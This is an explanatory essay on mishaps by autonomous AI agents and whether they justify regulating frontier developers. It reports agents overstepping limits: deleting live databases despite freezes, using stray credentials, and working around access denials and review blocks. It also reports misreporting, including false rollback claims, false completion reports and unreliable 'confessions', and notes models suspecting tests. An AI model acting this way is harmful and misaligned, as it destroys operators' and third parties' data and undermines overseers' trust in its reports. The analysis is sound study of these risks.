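# Autonomous AI agent mishaps as grounds for regulating frontier developers

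## What is an agent mishap, and who stands behind an agent?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments, with little human direction. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, manage files and buy things. Some agents have deleted company databases, acted without permission or repeated an error faster than people could stop it. An agent mishap is a harmful action by an agent that nobody with authority over the agent wanted and that no attacker or malicious user caused. Several companies usually stand behind an agent, and lawmakers who want fewer mishaps have to choose which of them to regulate. One candidate is the frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains the most capable models.

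### How an agent works

Suppose a company that runs conferences uses a booking agent, and an employee asks it to find a hotel room near the venue for each of forty speakers, for under £180 a night. The model reads the request, its standing instructions and a list of the tools it can use, then picks an action, such as searching a hotel site. Software carries out the search and feeds the result back to the model, which uses it to pick the next action. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the same loop in the manual for its agent software. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without calling another tool. In the manual's example, an agent asked to fix failing software tests runs the tests, reads two files, edits the code, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. A larger job can take dozens of actions.

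The employee chose the goal, and the agent worked out how to achieve it. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the first goal autonomy and the second solution autonomy, and they trace agents' unpredictability to solution autonomy. Nobody at the conference company decided which hotels to try, in what order, or what to do when one was full.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four components: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and guardrails. The tools are the services the agent can use, such as email or a payment system, and the environment is where it runs, including the files and websites it can reach. Different companies often supply these components, which makes it harder to assign fault.

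### Instructions and permissions

Suppose the employee adds, "Don't pay for anything without asking me." That is an instruction, a piece of text that the model reads. Permissions are what the agent's accounts and credentials technically allow it to do, regardless of its instructions. If the company has saved a card in the booking account with no spending limit, the agent can pay for all forty rooms without asking.

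Anthropic explains in the manual for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the software rather than the model enforces permission rules, while instructions only shape what the model tries to do. A person can set rules that allow an action, block it, or make the software ask first.

An agent can also lose instructions during a long session, when the software replaces older messages with a summary to save space. Anthropic warns that specific instructions given early on may be lost this way. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that a safety director at Meta gave this explanation after an agent deleted her emails, even though she had told it to wait for approval.

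Permissions are the firmer limit, but they have gaps too. Some of Claude Code's rules match the text of a command, so a rule against one wording can miss another that does the same thing. When a command is refused, the model receives the refusal like any other result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

People also give agents more access than the job needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by the cyber agencies of five countries, gives the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The agencies hold that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. People also loosen the limits as they get used to an agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action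 in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had probably changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising it.

### Three kinds of mishap

The conference company's agent could go wrong in each of these ways:

- Destroyed data: the employee asks it to remove duplicate reservations, and it deletes the whole reservation database.
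- Unauthorised transactions: she asks for quotes, and it pays for forty non-refundable rooms.
- One wrong action repeated at scale: it misreads a date and sends cancellation notices to 3,000 delegates before anyone notices.

In all of these cases, no person intervenes between the error and the harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, expect agent failures to do more damage than those of other AI systems for this reason. Most individual agent actions are harmless or can be undone. Anthropic examined about a million actions that agents took through its public service and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, with an email to a customer as the typical example. That is still around 8,000 actions. The figure is uncertain because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or simulated.

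Mishaps are easy to confuse with misuse and hijacking. If the employee tells the agent to block-book every hotel in town under false names so that a rival's event fails, that is misuse, because the agent has done what she wanted and she is at fault. Hijacking happens when hidden text in a web page or email, known as a prompt injection, redirects an agent. A fake hotel site might use one to get the company's card details from the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) counts hijacking as unintentional harm, because the agent's operator meant none. But hijacking involves a criminal, whereas only the companies and their customers can be held responsible for a mishap.

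The last thing to distinguish from an agent mishap is bad advice. If a chatbot gives the wrong date and the employee books the room herself, a human made the decision. Reed and colleagues see no shift in regulatory responsibility in that case, though they expect people to start rubber-stamping the system's suggestions. Agents that ask for approval have much the same problem, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. An employee who clicks "yes" on her thirty-eighth payment has formally authorised it, but it is less clear whether she wanted it.

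Most reported harm from agents seems to come from mishaps. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, gathered public reports of agent incidents and found no attacker in 62 of the 72 that caused real-world harm. In those 62, the agent did its assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a database shared by the test system and the live site. The count covers only incidents that became public, so the true proportion could differ.

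### Who stands behind the booking agent

Six parties have some connection with what the booking agent does.

- The developer trained the model. It controls the training, the tests before release and the terms on which it sells access, and it can suspend a customer's account.
- The application maker built the booking product on top of that model. It writes the standing instructions, picks the tools and decides whether the product asks before it pays.
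- The operator is the conference company, which put the agent to work. It connects its card, mailbox and reservation database, and it can set limits on all of them.
- Infrastructure providers run what lies underneath, such as the cloud service that stores the database and the service that processes payments. They control how much a single login can reach, and often whether a deletion takes effect at once or can be reversed.
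- The user is the employee. She words the request, answers the approval prompts and can interrupt. For someone who books a private holiday, user and operator are the same person.
- The third party is a stranger whose reservation the agent cancels to free up a room. She controls nothing.

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

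One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic is both the developer of Claude and the application maker of Claude Code. A developer that tests its own agent before release is also its operator.

The labels vary between texts. The EU's AI Act, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes it, calls the party that uses a system "under its authority" the deployer, which here means the conference company. The Act calls the party that develops a system and markets it under its own name the "provider", which here means the application maker. Reed and colleagues instead call the application maker the "deployer".

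Knowledge about an agent, like control over it, is divided among several parties. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know the failure modes of their models but not how customers will use them, and that users, who do know the use, may never hear of the failure modes. Even while the agent is running, the developer in the set-up that Chocron and colleagues describe sees only the text that goes into and comes out of the model, the time, and the customer's account. It does not see the tools or what they did. The stranger can see that her room has been cancelled, but not which agent cancelled it or whose account it ran on.

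### Paying afterwards and regulating beforehand

The law can respond to the stranger's loss by making someone compensate her afterwards. It can also regulate companies in advance, imposing duties and penalising breaches whether or not they cause harm. Compensation depends on a victim finding the right defendant and proving a case, while regulation depends on someone foreseeing the danger well enough to write a rule about it. The two overlap in practice, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

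Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, for instance by giving an agent a login that can cancel other people's rooms. Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not anyone took care. Product liability is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software. Pure economic loss, a term that matters a great deal for agents, is financial loss without injury or damage to property, such as the stranger's extra hotel bill. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, often does not compensate it.

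Rules made in advance can apply to the use of an agent or to the model inside it. A deployment rule binds whoever deploys an agent in a certain setting. A legislature might, for example, require any business that lets an agent spend money to cap the amount and keep a log. A frontier-developer rule binds a company because it trains highly capable models, no matter who deploys them. Such a rule might require the company to test, before release, how often a model takes destructive actions without asking, and to report serious incidents afterwards.

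The spending cap would apply to the conference company whichever model its product used. The testing duty would apply to the developer even if the company had set every limit correctly, but not to the maker of a small, weak model, though an agent built on that model could wipe the same database. So a rule for frontier developers only loosely targets mishaps, unless the most capable models also cause the most harmful ones.

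The EU's AI Act contains duties of both types. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) divides the Act's duties among providers of powerful general-purpose models, providers of systems, and deployers. It argues that some risks are best dealt with in the model, such as leaks of sensitive training data and the production of prohibited content. Neither is much like a deleted database, which a backup or a login with fewer permissions might have saved without any change to the model.

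One argument against regulating developers is that their work is far removed from the eventual harm. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) stresses that this distance is much greater for a general-purpose model than for a system built for a single task. The developer of the booking agent's model, for example, may never have thought about hotels. An argument for regulating developers is that a few of them supply the models for a great many products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an improvement in three companies' training could reach almost the whole market. Reed and colleagues, whose project is partly funded by Microsoft, would leave the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the agent, but they think it wrong to put the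 full burden on any one party.

Whether mishaps are grounds for regulating frontier developers depends on whether the developer is responsible and, politically, on whether anyone outside the industry cares enough to act. If the conference company gave its agent a card with no spending limit, the obvious remedy is to set one. If agents in different products built on the same model keep paying after being told to ask first, the cause is probably closer to the model's training. A company that loses its own reservations to an agent it chose to use may not get much public sympathy, though a stranger who arrives at midnight to find her room gone might get more if she learns that an agent was involved.

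## What have agents done, and what did it cost?

In the best-known mishaps, the people who lost something worked in software, so deleted databases and files make up much of the public record and wrong purchases hardly appear. Developers have had trouble with their own agents too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. However, a developer that runs its own agent is in a different position from an ordinary operator.

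### Destroyed data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit that builds software from plain-English requests. The project was under a "code and action freeze", so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune reported that the agent ran commands anyway and wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

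When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried it and recovered the data, but an operator who believed the answer might have given up. The agent also produced an apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part" and an explanation that it had panicked. Neither is good evidence of what went wrong, since both came from the system that was wrong about the rollback.

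Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These were all changes to Replit's product. Fortune's report does not identify the AI model the product was using.

The DataTalks.Club case is better documented, because the victim published an hour-by-hour account. Alexey Grigorev runs the club's online course platform. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. Both sites relied on Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list, called a state file, of what it has built. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes this sequence:

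1. He put the new site on the same infrastructure as the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without the list, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began building it again. He noticed and stopped it.
3. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it.
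4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev missed this.
5. The agent announced that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command, as a cleaner method than deleting items one at a time. That sounded logical to him, so he let it go ahead.

The command deleted the live platform, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the recovered database held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had upgraded his support plan at midnight to get faster help, which added about 10% to his cloud bill.

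Unlike Lemkin's agent, which broke an order to leave things alone, Grigorev's was told to delete some things and did so using the wrong list. Grigorev called the incident "my fault", stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and added deletion protection and backups that Terraform does not manage. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) was published, and neither account mentions a change to Claude Code.

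Some victims did not get their data back. Also in July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist renames the file instead, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it until only the last was left, according to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025). Gupta filed a bug report. He had only been testing the tool, so the files may not have been worth much, and nobody has put a price on them.

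In February 2026, an agent used by Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, lost her instruction to wait for approval. The agent was OpenClaw, free software that people run on their own computers with a model of their choice. Yue had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but when she connected it to her main one, it deleted more than 200 emails, TechBriefly (2026) reported. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. ForkLog quotes her calling it a "rookie mistake".

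### Unauthorised transactions

There are few documented cases of agents spending money without permission. In the clearest one, in February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and it bought eggs without asking him. *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database gives the cost as $31.43, but the NZ Herald version of the column notes that the agent had reported a total of $19.68. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask the user before any purchase. The company acknowledged that the agent had failed to do this and promised to improve the safeguard. The sum is small, but this is one of the few cases in which the developer confirmed both the rule and the failure.

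An agent made a much larger transfer a year later. On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and gave the agent a share. Soon afterwards a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent him all its LOBSTAR tokens, about 5% of the total supply.

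The loss is hard to value. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000, and Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) valued them at $441,788. The recipient sold some of them for about $40,000. Observers suspected a misplaced decimal or an interface error. Blockchain transfers are irreversible, but the tokens had been a gift, so Pash lost a windfall. The story about the uncle was presumably a joke or a con, which makes the case similar to hijacking, although the stranger received far more than he had asked for.

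There are so few cases partly because most agents could not easily buy anything until the autumn of 2026. In June, a panel at a technology conference agreed that security protocols, missing standards and retailers' policies stood in the way, according to Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. But no one is ready* (2026). Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that by late October more than 10 million people had used it and had bought so much that Meta had to get the payments company Stripe to raise its credit limits.

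The number of those people who let Muse spend money is less certain. Wallstreetcn's *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈*, a Chinese report of Zuckerberg's call with investors, puts it at over a quarter of users, with an average purchase above $200. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, refers to a quarter of "engaged" users, which is a smaller group. Weeks after the launch, about 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The number of buyers was therefore probably between 750,000 (a quarter of 3 million) and 2.5 million (a quarter of 10 million).

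OpenAI's rival product, Dots, can also make purchases. OpenAI first limited it to subscribers on a $100 plan, then on 2 December 2026 opened it to those who pay $20 a month and launched it in Europe. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) does not give the number of users.

If one Muse buyer in a thousand had received something they never asked for, there would already be between 750 and 2,500 such buyers. The true rate may be lower, since Muse seeks approval for more sensitive actions, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). But wrong purchases would also be hard to detect, because a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published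 in November 2026, warns consumers about unwanted purchases by AI agents but has to open with an imaginary victim.

### Outages and errors at scale

The most disputed case happened in December 2025, when engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, from the same report, that Amazon's AI tools had the permissions of a human operator and that nobody had to review their changes.

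Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any tool, or a person typing by hand, could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". It also made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

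These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon disputes the cause and the scale, but its statement does not include a denial that Kiro made the change, and both versions are consistent with an agent that had too much access and deleted a live environment. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the settings. Its account of the scale is more convincing than the competing one, because it names the service and the region, and AWS customers could contradict it. Outages of this kind can also happen without an AI agent. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that a 15-hour AWS failure two months earlier disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, and that Amazon blamed it on a bug in its automation software.

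Amazon's shopping site and app then had a run of outages in March 2026. An internal document seen by CNBC and the Financial Times listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference disappeared before the meeting the document was prepared for. According to Nolan, Amazon maintained that only one incident involved AI, and that its cause was an engineering team's error that the company's systems had allowed to spread too far. "AI-assisted" could also mean that an engineer read and approved AI-written code, in which case a person made the decision and the outage was not an agent mishap.

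Neither Amazon episode is firm evidence of an agent repeating an error across a large business. The clearest examples of an error spreading faster than the person in charge could respond are small. Gupta's agent applied one false assumption to file after file, and Yue's kept deleting emails while she ran to her computer.

### An experiment with fewer limits

People choose which mishaps to post about, so an experiment is a useful check. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenClaw agents in early 2026. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, persistent memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own standing instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers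 interacted with them, sometimes making ordinary requests and sometimes trying to make them fail.

The team wrote up eleven failures. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and got stuck in loops that used up computing resources. One agent, which had no tool for deleting an email, tried to protect a secret by disabling its email program, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

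Those false reports are the finding most relevant to real mishaps. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback and Gupta's about the folder. A user who relied on either agent for information would have had no way to know it was wrong.

The study shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and one success was enough to demonstrate a weakness. Several of the failures were hijackings that depended on someone impersonating an owner or manipulating the agent. Some attempts failed. Agents refused to help forge an email, for instance, and rejected one attempt at manipulation. The agents were also less independent than Shapira and colleagues had expected. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. An agent that worked more smoothly might have done less damage through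 confusion, or more damage because nobody was stepping in.

### How many mishaps have there been?

Nobody knows everything agents have done or how much harm it caused, and the published counts measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted 72 incidents with real-world harm, most of them mishaps. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026. The Centre's count covers any covert, deceptive or unrequested action by an agent or chatbot, so it could include a lie that harmed no one, and the larger number is not evidence that mishaps increased tenfold.

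Incident databases depend on somebody publishing a report, and often on somebody else noticing it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI of every kind, created its entry on Yue's emails, *Incident 1542* (2026), almost four months after the event, and the entry rests on a single news story. No database will record an error that nobody notices, or one for which a vendor refunds a customer in return for silence. Even a 13-hour interruption at AWS became public only because four people talked to a newspaper. Near misses also go unrecorded. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a firm that reviews code, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but would have taken down the company's live database if deployed.

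The databases also overstate some cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news stories and summarises them with AI. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) records that Grigorev "lost" the data, although he had it back within a day. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines the deletion of a user's files with a security flaw that let data leak out, so anyone counting entries would count two different problems as one. Accounts of the same incident also differ on basic facts. TechBriefly reports that Yue's agent deleted more than 200 emails, the AI Incident Database says it attempted to delete them, and Axios says it deleted files from her Mac.

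Many entries also rely on one person's account. The reports about Gemini CLI were based on a post by Gupta, and Vanlightly notes in *Remediation* that the post later disappeared. The sequence Gupta described is technically plausible, but nobody else can now check it easily. The best-supported cases have confirmation from another source: Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion, OpenAI acknowledged the egg purchase, and Lobstar Wilde's transfer is on a public blockchain.

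### The range of losses

The documented losses range from $31.43 for Fowler's eggs to $441,788 for the LOBSTAR tokens, though the latter is a paper value that a seller might not have received. Most of the data losses have no dollar figure. Grigorev paid about 10% more for cloud services and lost a day, Lemkin recovered his database, and Gupta lost his files permanently. None of these accounts includes a value for the hours people spent on repairs, which may well have been the largest cost.

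In the cases that became public, the losses fell mostly on people who had chosen to use an agent. Some outsiders were also affected. Grigorev's students could not reach their coursework for a day. The worst documented harm to outsiders followed the deletion of a database at PocketOS. The company restored a three-month-old backup, but its car-rental customers still had significant gaps in their data. PocketOS's cloud provider told Chandler that it had since restored the data.

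## Was the fault in the model, the product or the permissions?

The PocketOS deletion is a good case for answering this question because the company and its cloud provider, Railway, both published accounts of it and disagree on some points. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Its coding agent came from Cursor, an application maker, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted the deleted database.

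### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 the agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of cloud storage. Anthropic could have made that less likely by training the model to stop and report login problems. Cursor could have made its software block deletions until a person approved them. Crane points out that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and that PocketOS had added written safety rules of its own.

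The agent then needed a working credential. It found an API token, which serves as a password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services and did not know that it could also delete stored data. Cursor could have confined the agent to the files its task required, and PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent could not read it.

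The two companies disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane complained that every Railway token has full power over a customer's account. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project and environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope. He conceded that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Railway is probably right that narrower tokens existed, since any customer could check. But a project token restricts where its holder can act more than which actions they can take. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, a token limited to that service might still have been enough to delete its data.

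The agent used the token to send Railway a single command, which deleted the volume holding the live database in nine seconds. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command from software took effect at once. Railway could have prevented the loss by applying the same delay to both.

Crane understood from Railway's documentation that the backups were on the same volume and had been lost with it, which left him with the three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect their cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS could have avoided most of this by keeping a recent copy with a second provider.

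Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer. More than 30 hours after the deletion, it still could not tell Crane whether the data was recoverable. Once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane, the company restored everything within 30 minutes, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Most of the delay was therefore apparently organisational.

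Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token and an old part of Railway's system that lacked the 48-hour delay. Railway has since added the delay to deletions by software and to the deletion of backups. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report includes no reply from either. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and put off the question of the model's responsibility. He cited a December 2025 incident in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent ran more commands anyway. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the feature that should have stopped it.

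Several of these measures would each have saved the data, so looking for a single cause makes little sense. Brinsa (2026) stresses in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been given. That is technically true, but PocketOS had not knowingly given it the token, and a human contractor who used a password found in an unrelated folder would get some of the blame.

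One incident cannot show how much of the fault was in the model and how much in Cursor's product, because the two acted together. A similar failure with a later model is some evidence that the model was partly at fault. Antipov (July 2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. That agent also had very broad access. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and nobody publishes how often agents meet the same problem and stop to ask.

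### The "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treated this as a written confession, but the model generated it as it generates all text, by continuing what was already in its context. By then the context included the safety rules, a log of the deletion and Crane's question. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation whatever caused the deletion, and a different model could probably have written much the same one from the same text. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details for this reason.

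Anyone with the logs can check parts of the reply, such as which command the agent sent. Other parts are doubtful. The reply quotes a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the deletion was not a git command, so the rule did not strictly cover it. The reply is also the only evidence for the motive it gives, that the agent had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the test environment.

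Even the reasoning that a model writes before it answers can leave out what influenced it. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a user suggests an answer to a moral question. GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the question without mentioning that the suggestion had swayed it, whereas the older GPT-5.5 frequently mentioned it. An explanation that a model writes afterwards, in reply to an angry customer, is presumably weaker evidence.

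Looking inside the model is more promising. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. If that is right and also holds for the models in ordinary coding tools, another written rule would do little good, because the model already represents the action as forbidden.

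### How far can training reduce such acts?

Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's recent cards are more useful here because they give scores for successive models on the same tests.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, on a coding task in a workspace where a user had made their own changes, and scored how well it avoided overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5, scoring 0.83 to its 0.88. The smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI had used extra instructions to keep earlier models careful, and it trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. When a model also had to complete the task correctly, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44.

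OpenAI also found that Sol took severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 on the company's own coding work. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol could not find them, so it cleared three others instead, possibly destroying unsaved work. In another, when a job could not read its files, Sol searched hidden folders for credentials and copied them to another machine. Most of what went wrong at PocketOS also happened in these two cases, which involved a different developer's model in a different product. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the model being overeager and treating anything not clearly prohibited as permitted.

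Two months later GPT-6 Astra did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in simulated workplace applications, such as email and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and files or accounts that are easy to confuse. Every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions on when the agent must ask the user before acting.

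| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Giving the old model a page of instructions worked about as well as training a new one at preventing unauthorised transactions, but the new model made far more difference to messages to outsiders. The effects of the instructions and the training are hard to separate because OpenAI trained its models to follow the policy. The same instructions might work less well if an application maker gave them to a model without that training. These tasks are also harder than ordinary work, so the 4.3% does not mean that one in 23 ordinary purchases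 goes wrong.

In the test closest to PocketOS's first step, the agent runs into a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that the situations were mostly low-stakes and that the test ran without the safeguards in its products. Still, even Astra's rate is high for an operator who has left a powerful token unsecured.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with software simulating the results of each action. A monitoring model flagged severe behaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 73 tasks for Sol (0.135%) and 34 for Astra (0.063%). However, Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, the behaviour that caused the damage at PocketOS. In 9.6% of tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, against 2.8% for Sol. A model that suspects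 a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so suspicion probably does not explain the improvement.

Clear instructions still matter for the better model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This small change in wording made a large difference, but operators can only rule out actions they anticipate.

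Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two tests of destructiveness. One uses an artificial computer system, and the other has the new model continue transcripts of real Claude Code sessions. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the final version attempted destructive behaviour in 0.3% of cases. It also reports that the model was less destructive in the Claude Code test than Opus 4.6, the model used at PocketOS. The 0.3% is not comparable with any of OpenAI's figures, because the tasks and the definitions of harm differ. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on OpenAI's card, judges that Sol was much worse at avoiding destructive actions than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models.

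The same commentary objects to using tests on mundane tasks to draw conclusions about a model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match its makers' intentions. That objection is fair against a claim that a model is safe in general, but it matters less for mishaps, which mostly happen during mundane tasks. The results suggest that a developer can cut the rate of harmful actions by half or more between versions, and that the rate can also rise, as it did from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

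### Confirmations, credentials and backups

Application makers and operators can reduce the damage without waiting for a better model. A confirmation step works best when software enforces it. Crane wants destructive commands to require an approval that the agent cannot give itself, such as a code sent to someone's phone. OpenAI's coding product has a second model that reviews risky commands and can block them. After a command was blocked, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of test runs, mostly by trying something similar, and Astra never did.

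Narrow credentials are a firmer limit, but they only help if the agent can't reach any others. In one flagged task in OpenAI's replay, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages. An operator has to find and secure every other credential within the agent's reach, including any whose permissions the operator has misunderstood, as Crane had.

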